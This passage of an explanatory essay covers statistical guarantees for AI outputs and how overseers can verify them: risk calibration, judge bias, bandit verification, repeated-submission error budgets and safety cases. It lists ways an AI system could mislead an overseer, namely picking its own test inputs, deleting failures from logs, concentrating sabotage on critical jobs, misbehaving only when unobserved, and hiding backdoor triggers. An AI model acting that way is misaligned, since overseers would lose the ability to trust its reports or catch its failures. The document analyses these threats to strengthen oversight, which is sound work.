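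The guarantee limits an average over both the situations and the calibration samples. Unlike a certificate with δ = 0.05, it doesn't give 95 percent confidence that this particular β is safe, and it doesn't apply to any single action.

It rests on three main assumptions:

- **The reference policy is safe.** Its true average harm must be at most α. Any baseline whose risk the designers accept will do, and the audits give a check on this, though a harm that the auditors miss will escape the check too.
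- **The environment is stationary.** The method corrects for changes in the system's own behaviour, but if customers start sending different requests, the designers have to recalibrate or accept a weaker guarantee.
- **The harm is measurable.** Someone must be able to score it on the old model's actions, and it must have a known maximum.

The method also needs the probability of each output under both policies. As with consensus sampling, that is hard to calculate for a model that reasons before it answers. But the cap solves the problem of untested cases. If the old model would never produce some output, β times its probability is zero, so the new system never produces it either. This also rules out brilliant programs that the old model could never write.

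### Three experiments

The first experiment tested only the calibration step, on a task with no policy to cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and the method removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The harm was the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce that share. For example, if the most confident of four claims is the only false one, a threshold that keeps only that claim raises the share from 25 to 100 percent. Earlier methods of this kind had no finite-sample guarantee for such cases. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the average share at or below every target level. It also retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

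In the second experiment, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. It prioritized records with the most uncertain predictions, which tended to break an artificial feasibility rule. With α at 0.2, the cap kept violations to the target of 20 percent while the model's prediction error fell. The error was sometimes lower than without the cap, perhaps because the model wasted fewer selections on infeasible records.

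The third used a small language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. The share of infeasible sequences rose above 80 percent without the cap, but the designers could control that share with it. Risk levels above 0.6 also gave slightly better sequences than using no cap.

These experiments support the claim that a cap need not reduce performance, but their risk levels are far from those that matter for dangerous behaviour. An infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation. Holding a harm to one in 100,000 at a pressure of 10 would require about a million audited cases for the imaginary program alone.

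### When the judge's errors depend on the agent

A shift can also undermine a correction for a biased judge. Ameur and colleagues (November 2026) study a common shortcut for comparing AI agents, in which the tester measures a judge's error rates once, on a hand-labelled sample, and uses them to correct every agent's score. But a judge's errors may depend on the agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it took, which differs between agents.

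Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of successes in short runs but only 50 percent in long ones, and wrongly passes 10 percent of all failures. In the labelled sample, 80 percent of the successes come from short runs, so the tester uses a single recognition rate of 82 percent. The first agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, and all its successes come in long runs. The judge passes 34 percent of its work, and the correction gives (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.82 − 0.10) = 0.33. The second agent succeeds on 50 percent of tasks, and all its successes come in short runs. The judge passes 50 percent of its work, and the correction gives 0.56, well above the better agent's 0.33.

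In general, if an agent's true success rate is θ, the corrected score is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(s - s_0) + (1-\theta)(t_0 - t)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}.$$

Here s is the share of this agent's successes that the judge labels correctly, t is the same share for its failures, and s₀ and t₀ are the corresponding shares in the labelled sample. More runs don't reduce this error.

The assumed drop in accuracy is plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Taking a majority vote over several calls to the same judge can make the drop larger. If the calls err independently, a majority vote of three raises a recognition rate of 88 percent to 96 percent but lowers a rate of 36 percent to 30 percent.

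In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the single correction was wrong by up to 0.245, even with perfect knowledge of the judge's average error rates. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 1.6 percent of the time, and it never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of run requires many labels. With 48 kinds, 600 labels gave enough data for only 21 percent of the target runs, and 4,800 labels gave enough for 80 percent.

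Random audits of each agent's own runs avoid the problem, because the evidence comes from the agent being assessed. The method resembles the inverse-probability correction for biased judges, but uses a prediction learned from other audits instead of the judge's score. In the four-agent benchmark, it kept the largest bias below 0.003, and its intervals contained the true value 94 to 95 percent of the time. With 48 kinds of run, auditing 12 percent of runs gave an average error of about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the kind-by-kind correction with 4,800 labels.

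A tester can combine these audits with a confidence sequence and stop at any time, but the theorem covers only a single frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. If the developers update the agent, the tester has to start a new sequence.

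## Can an overseer rely on the certificate?

Suppose an AI system delivers a date-conversion program with a report that it passed 120 of 150 tests, which gives 95 percent confidence that its true pass rate is above 0.70. The arithmetic is right, but the overseer saw none of the tests, so the report is only as trustworthy as the system that wrote it. If the overseer runs 150 tests on their own inputs and gets the same result, they can draw the same conclusion without trusting the system.

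A reported certificate can mislead in at least four ways:

- If the system chooses the test inputs, or learns them in advance, it can write a program that stores the answers to those 150 inputs and fails on everything else.
- If it keeps the record, it can leave out failures. A program with a true pass rate of 0.60 passes about 120 of 200 tests, and deleting 50 of the 80 failures leaves 120 passes out of 150.
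- If it decides when to stop, it can wait for a lucky streak.
- If it decides which attempts to report, it can test many bad programs and hand over only the one that passed.

A confidence sequence solves the third problem if the overseer has the complete record and calculates the interval. To solve the others, the overseer has to draw the inputs, keep the log and count the attempts. The program must also be unable to distinguish the overseer's tests from real use. If a biased judge does the scoring, the overseer also needs human audits to correct for the bias.

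Cryptography can't replace these tests. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model. A cryptographic proof can show that the company ran the computation it promised, but not that the model is good. The company may have used skewed data, and even flawless training on good data sometimes produces a poor model.

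### Is checking cheaper than searching?

Testing a solution against a fixed bar takes far less work than the system's search, so the overseer doesn't have to repeat the search. The system may have written a million drafts, but the overseer tests only the one it submits. About 350 tests give a 95 percent chance of confirming that a program with a pass rate of 0.80 is above a bar of 0.70. As long as the test inputs are new to the system, a program below the bar has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, no matter how many drafts the system wrote.

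Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar comparison for classifiers, which are rules that sort cases into two groups. Suppose we know that some rule in a given family makes no errors. Checking that a proposed rule has an error rate below ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases. Finding such a rule from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Since d can be as large as you like, there is no limit to how many more labelled cases finding a rule can take than checking one.

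The claim that nothing better exists is much harder to check. An overseer can easily measure that a classifier has an error rate of 15 percent, but that rate could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of the family. The coin-swapping argument from Mannor and Tsitsiklis applies to a checker too. Even if the system has named the best coin, the overseer still has to toss all the others enough times to rule out that one of them is better.

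Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, show that certifying a good candidate can take far more tests than finding one. If one candidate in ten is good, a search finds one after about ten draws on average, however many candidates there are. But certifying it as near the best takes at least one test of every candidate. They simulated "funny" or "unfunny" votes on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. The LUCB algorithm needed several million votes to certify a caption as within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm, which never issues a certificate, settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB did, for a wide range of tolerances.

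An overseer who insists on a certificate that the solution is near-best may therefore have to run millions of tests long after the system has found a good one.

### Search first, then verify

Known structure can make "nothing better exists" cheaper to check. Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, uses this to speed up the search for the best candidate:

1. Explore until one candidate is probably the best, with modest confidence such as 90 percent. Also record which comparisons would prove it.
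2. Verify the candidate at the full confidence level, making only those comparisons.
3. If the verification fails, go back to step 1.

The search usually succeeds the first time, so the expected work is close to that of one search plus one verification. The work of searching doesn't depend on δ, because the search needs only modest confidence, but the work of verification grows with log(1/δ). When δ is small enough, finding and verifying the best candidate therefore takes only slightly more work than verifying it alone.

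One of Karnin's examples is the duelling bandit, in which each test compares two candidates. Suppose people compare the outputs of 100 programs in pairs, and we know there is a Condorcet winner, a program that beats each of the others in more than half of their comparisons. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the exploration phase selects, for each of the other 99 programs, an opponent that beats it. A program that loses to any other can't be the winner, so it is enough to verify those 99 defeats rather than test all 4,950 possible pairs.

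*Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020) gives the order of the total cost as

$$\frac{n^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{n}{\Delta^2}\log(1/\delta),$$

where n is the number of programs and Δ measures how far the win rates are from 50 percent. With 100 programs and Δ at 0.1, leaving out constants, the search takes a million comparisons. Verification takes about 30,000 at 95 percent confidence and 138,000 when δ is one in a million. The two costs become equal only when δ is around 10⁻⁴³, so Karnin's result about very high confidence is a long way from ordinary practice. For an overseer, though, the large difference at 95 percent is good news. The AI system can do the search and name the 99 defeats, and the overseer can check them for about 3 percent of the cost.

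The overseer doesn't have to trust the system's list, because the check will probably fail if the list names an opponent that doesn't really win. But the overseer does have to be right about the problem's structure, including whether a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no option beats both of the others. A system that prefers A can truthfully report that B loses to A and C loses to B. Both defeats will pass any number of tests, so an overseer who assumes that a winner exists will certify A, even though C beats it.

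Unimodal bandits, where the true values rise to a single peak and then fall, have a similar weakness. Suppose the date converter's setting has 101 possible values, and its pass rate is 0.90 at the peak and 0.85 on either side. An overseer who knows there is only one peak can confirm where it is by testing three settings, about 3,300 times each. If there is a second, higher peak elsewhere, those tests won't reveal it. Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues (2024), in *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits*, show that knowing there is one peak helps far less with finding it. Only the best candidate and its neighbours contribute to the part of the test count that grows with the required confidence, but in the worst case the search still takes a number of tests proportional to the number of candidates.

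Karnin's bound also applies only to the average number of tests. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected to this in the published reviews of the paper (2016). *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that the number of comparisons that is enough in all but a fraction δ of runs can exceed the average by a factor as large as the number of candidates.

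### Help from a system nobody trusts

Goldwasser and colleagues study how much an untrusted system can help with checking in general. In their model, PAC verification, a "prover" proposes a classifier and exchanges messages with a "verifier", who can draw labelled cases independently. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- With an honest prover, the verifier ends up with a near-best classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.
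- With any other prover, however clever and however much computing power it has, the verifier either rejects or ends up with a near-best classifier, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

In one family of classifiers, the prover's help saves many samples. Suppose a date converter gives each answer a confidence score, and the customer wants a cutoff above which to accept answers. The AI system proposes a cutoff of 0.6, and claims that 10 percent of all cases are right answers with scores below 0.6 and another 10 percent are wrong answers with scores of 0.6 or more. A higher cutoff would still reject all of the first group, and a lower one would still accept all of the second. If the claim is true, every cutoff has an error rate of at least 10 percent, so the proposed one, with an error rate of 20 percent, is at most twice as bad as the best. The overseer only has to check the sizes of the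 two groups, which takes a fixed number of samples for a given precision.

Suppose there are d kinds of document, each with its own cutoff, and the system makes a similar claim for each kind. Ignoring constants and logarithms, checking the claims one by one would take about d samples, as would learning the cutoffs without the system's help. Goldwasser and colleagues instead test whether the errors as a whole are distributed as the system claims, which takes only about √d samples. With 10,000 kinds of document, the overseer needs on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000.

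Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² samples when nothing is known about the best achievable error, so no family allows a bigger saving in d than this. They also achieve √d for another family, without the factor of two.

In other families, the prover's help barely reduces the number of samples the overseer needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one in which the right answer is always to accept, but every classifier wrongly rejects exactly half of the possible cases. The best classifier is the one whose wrongly rejected cases come up least often. The prover can name it, but the overseer can't check the claim without learning which cases are rare, and that takes about as many samples as finding the best classifier without help.

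An untrusted system can also supply data that the overseer can't collect. In another protocol from the same paper, the prover can look up the right answer for any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for the answers it needs, but arranges the questions so that it already knows a random subset of the answers. It will therefore probably catch a prover that lies often enough to matter.

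These savings depend on a simple family of rules with known structure. An overseer who receives arbitrary programs has no such structure to use, so "clears the bar" is usually the more practical claim to check.

### Repeated submissions

A fixed δ protects the overseer against one bad submission, but the system may keep trying. Suppose it submits 100 bad programs, one after another, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the overseer's tests. The chance that at least one passes is

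$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994.$$

It reaches 50 percent by the 14th submission. The system doesn't have to intend this. A developer who revises a program after each rejection and resubmits it has the same advantage.

The overseer can fix this by treating δ as a limit on the total error probability across all submissions. If the overseer expects at most 100 submissions, each can have an error probability of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The chance that at least one bad program passes is then at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.05. In the earlier example of a program at 0.80 and a bar of 0.70, this raises the number of tests per submission only from 150 to 380.

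If nobody knows how many submissions there will be, the k-th can have an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to δ even if the submissions never end:

$$\frac{\delta}{1 \times 2} + \frac{\delta}{2 \times 3} + \frac{\delta}{3 \times 4} + \dots = \delta.$$

The first submission then needs about 185 tests and the hundredth about 610. The budget holds even if the system learns from each rejection, because every new program is tested on fresh inputs and a bad one has at most its allotted chance of passing. The budget would no longer hold if inputs were reused, if the count were reset whenever the system renamed the program, or if the system could submit the same work to ten overseers with separate budgets.

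Statisticians call the chance of accepting at least one bad candidate the family-wise error rate. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also consider a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted candidates that are bad. The looser standard saves tests when mistakes do little harm, but a system could exploit it by submitting five bad programs along with 95 easy, good ones. If all 100 were accepted, only 5 percent would be bad.

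### Which errors occur

The budget limits how often the overseer accepts a bad program, but the system still chooses which programs are bad. It could submit honest work for 990 routine jobs and sabotage the ten that matter most. With a separate δ of 0.05 for each job, the overseer would wrongly accept an average of 0.5 programs out of 1,000, and any program it wrongly accepted would be for one of those ten jobs.

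The same problem arises within a single program. If a program fails on at most a fraction r of all inputs, its failure rate within a group that makes up a fraction s of those inputs can be as high as r/s. Suppose a program handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are critical, and is certified to fail on at most 1 percent of all requests. The certificate is correct as long as there are no more than 100 failures, wherever they occur. If 100 failures occur at random, about one will be on a critical request, but if the system chose where they occur, all 100 could be.

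The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prove that a well-designed training process produces a system that is right in all but a small fraction of cases. The team points out in its research agenda that learning theory normally treats the remaining failures as random, but the worst case for safety is a system advanced enough to control them strategically. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* adds that a system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where it can predict that supervision will fail. Ordinary benchmarks are too small to measure events that rare.

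### One catastrophic input in a million

Suppose a program converts dates correctly except on one input in a million, where it deletes the customer's records. It easily meets an average-case standard, which limits the failure rate over all inputs, but fails a worst-case standard, which requires it to be safe on every input. The right standard depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure costs £10, the expected cost is a thousandth of a penny per conversion, which hardly anyone would care about. If each failure costs £1 billion, the expected cost is £1,000 per conversion.

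An overseer who runs 350 tests has a 99.965 percent chance of missing the dangerous input. Even a million tests miss it 37 percent of the time. To work out how many are enough, write p for the failure rate the overseer wants to rule out. A program that fails at least that often passes n independent tests in a row with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This is no more than δ once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

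At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the overseer needs about 3/p tests without a single failure. This is the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 691,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

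A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million tests for the last row at 95 percent confidence. A failure rate just below one in a million would still cause about ten catastrophes, on average, in ten million uses. The failure rate must be below about one in 200 million for the chance of any catastrophe in those uses to be below 5 percent, and showing that takes about 600 million failure-free tests.

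An overseer who knows which kinds of input could cause the catastrophe needs far fewer tests. Suppose only requests to overwrite a record can cause it, and they make up one input in 1,000. A failure rate of one in a million over all inputs is then one in 1,000 among these requests, so about 3,000 failure-free tests on them are enough. But this works only for dangers the overseer has thought of.

The rule of three holds even for a program that someone designed to fail, as long as the tests are drawn at random from the conditions of use. The rule gives no protection against a trigger that never occurs in the tests, such as a date after the program's release or a password known only to an attacker. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a hidden trigger of this kind, called a backdoor, may be impossible to detect before the system encounters it. The institute is therefore also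 looking for ways to estimate the probability of very rare failures when random sampling can't, which remains an open problem.

### One part of a safety case

Given these limits, UK AISI doesn't expect a statistical guarantee to establish safety without other evidence. It wants to use such guarantees in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. The guarantees would be "asymptotic", meaning proofs that a training process will produce the desired behaviour given enough resources, such as training time and high-quality human data. The developer also needs evidence that the real training process came close to that result. The institute says such safety cases are still a long way off.

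Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work through an example. An AI agent does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. The developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The developers then have to defend four claims:

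1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. Systems that play it well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim deals with strategically placed failures. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a highly competent adversary could make it do. They then look for a setting where this harm is tolerable because a few bad actions can do only a little damage before the next round of retraining. For example, suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the developers reset the data centre. If at most 1 percent of its actions in each run are bad, it can take at most ten bad actions before the reset, too few for sabotage.

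The limit has to hold within every run, though. If it holds only on average over 100 runs, the agent can take 1,000 bad actions and could sabotage 20 runs by concentrating them there. In Buhl and colleagues' design, the debate checks every action and the agent is retrained at regular intervals, which should make this harder.

The argument fails if a single error could be catastrophic, because retraining after the error would come too late. Buhl and colleagues say that such high-stakes uses would need much stronger guarantees, including protection against a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument even for low-stakes uses. One major gap is that nobody knows how to rule out that the system avoided some successful strategies during training to stop training from reinforcing them.

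*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using safety cases mostly to justify a finished system at deployment. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use them throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. The difference matters for certificates because testing a finished program may reveal a danger that the designers could have removed much earlier. In the date-conversion example, if the designers had denied the program permission to delete records, the overseer wouldn't need three million tests to check that it doesn't delete them.

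Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that the overall case may be decent even if each part has flaws. How much this helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. If three checks each miss a dangerous system 10 percent of the time, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always miss the same systems. UK AISI warns that shared errors are a particular risk when an AI system supplies the evidence, because many apparently separate pieces may come from the same source.
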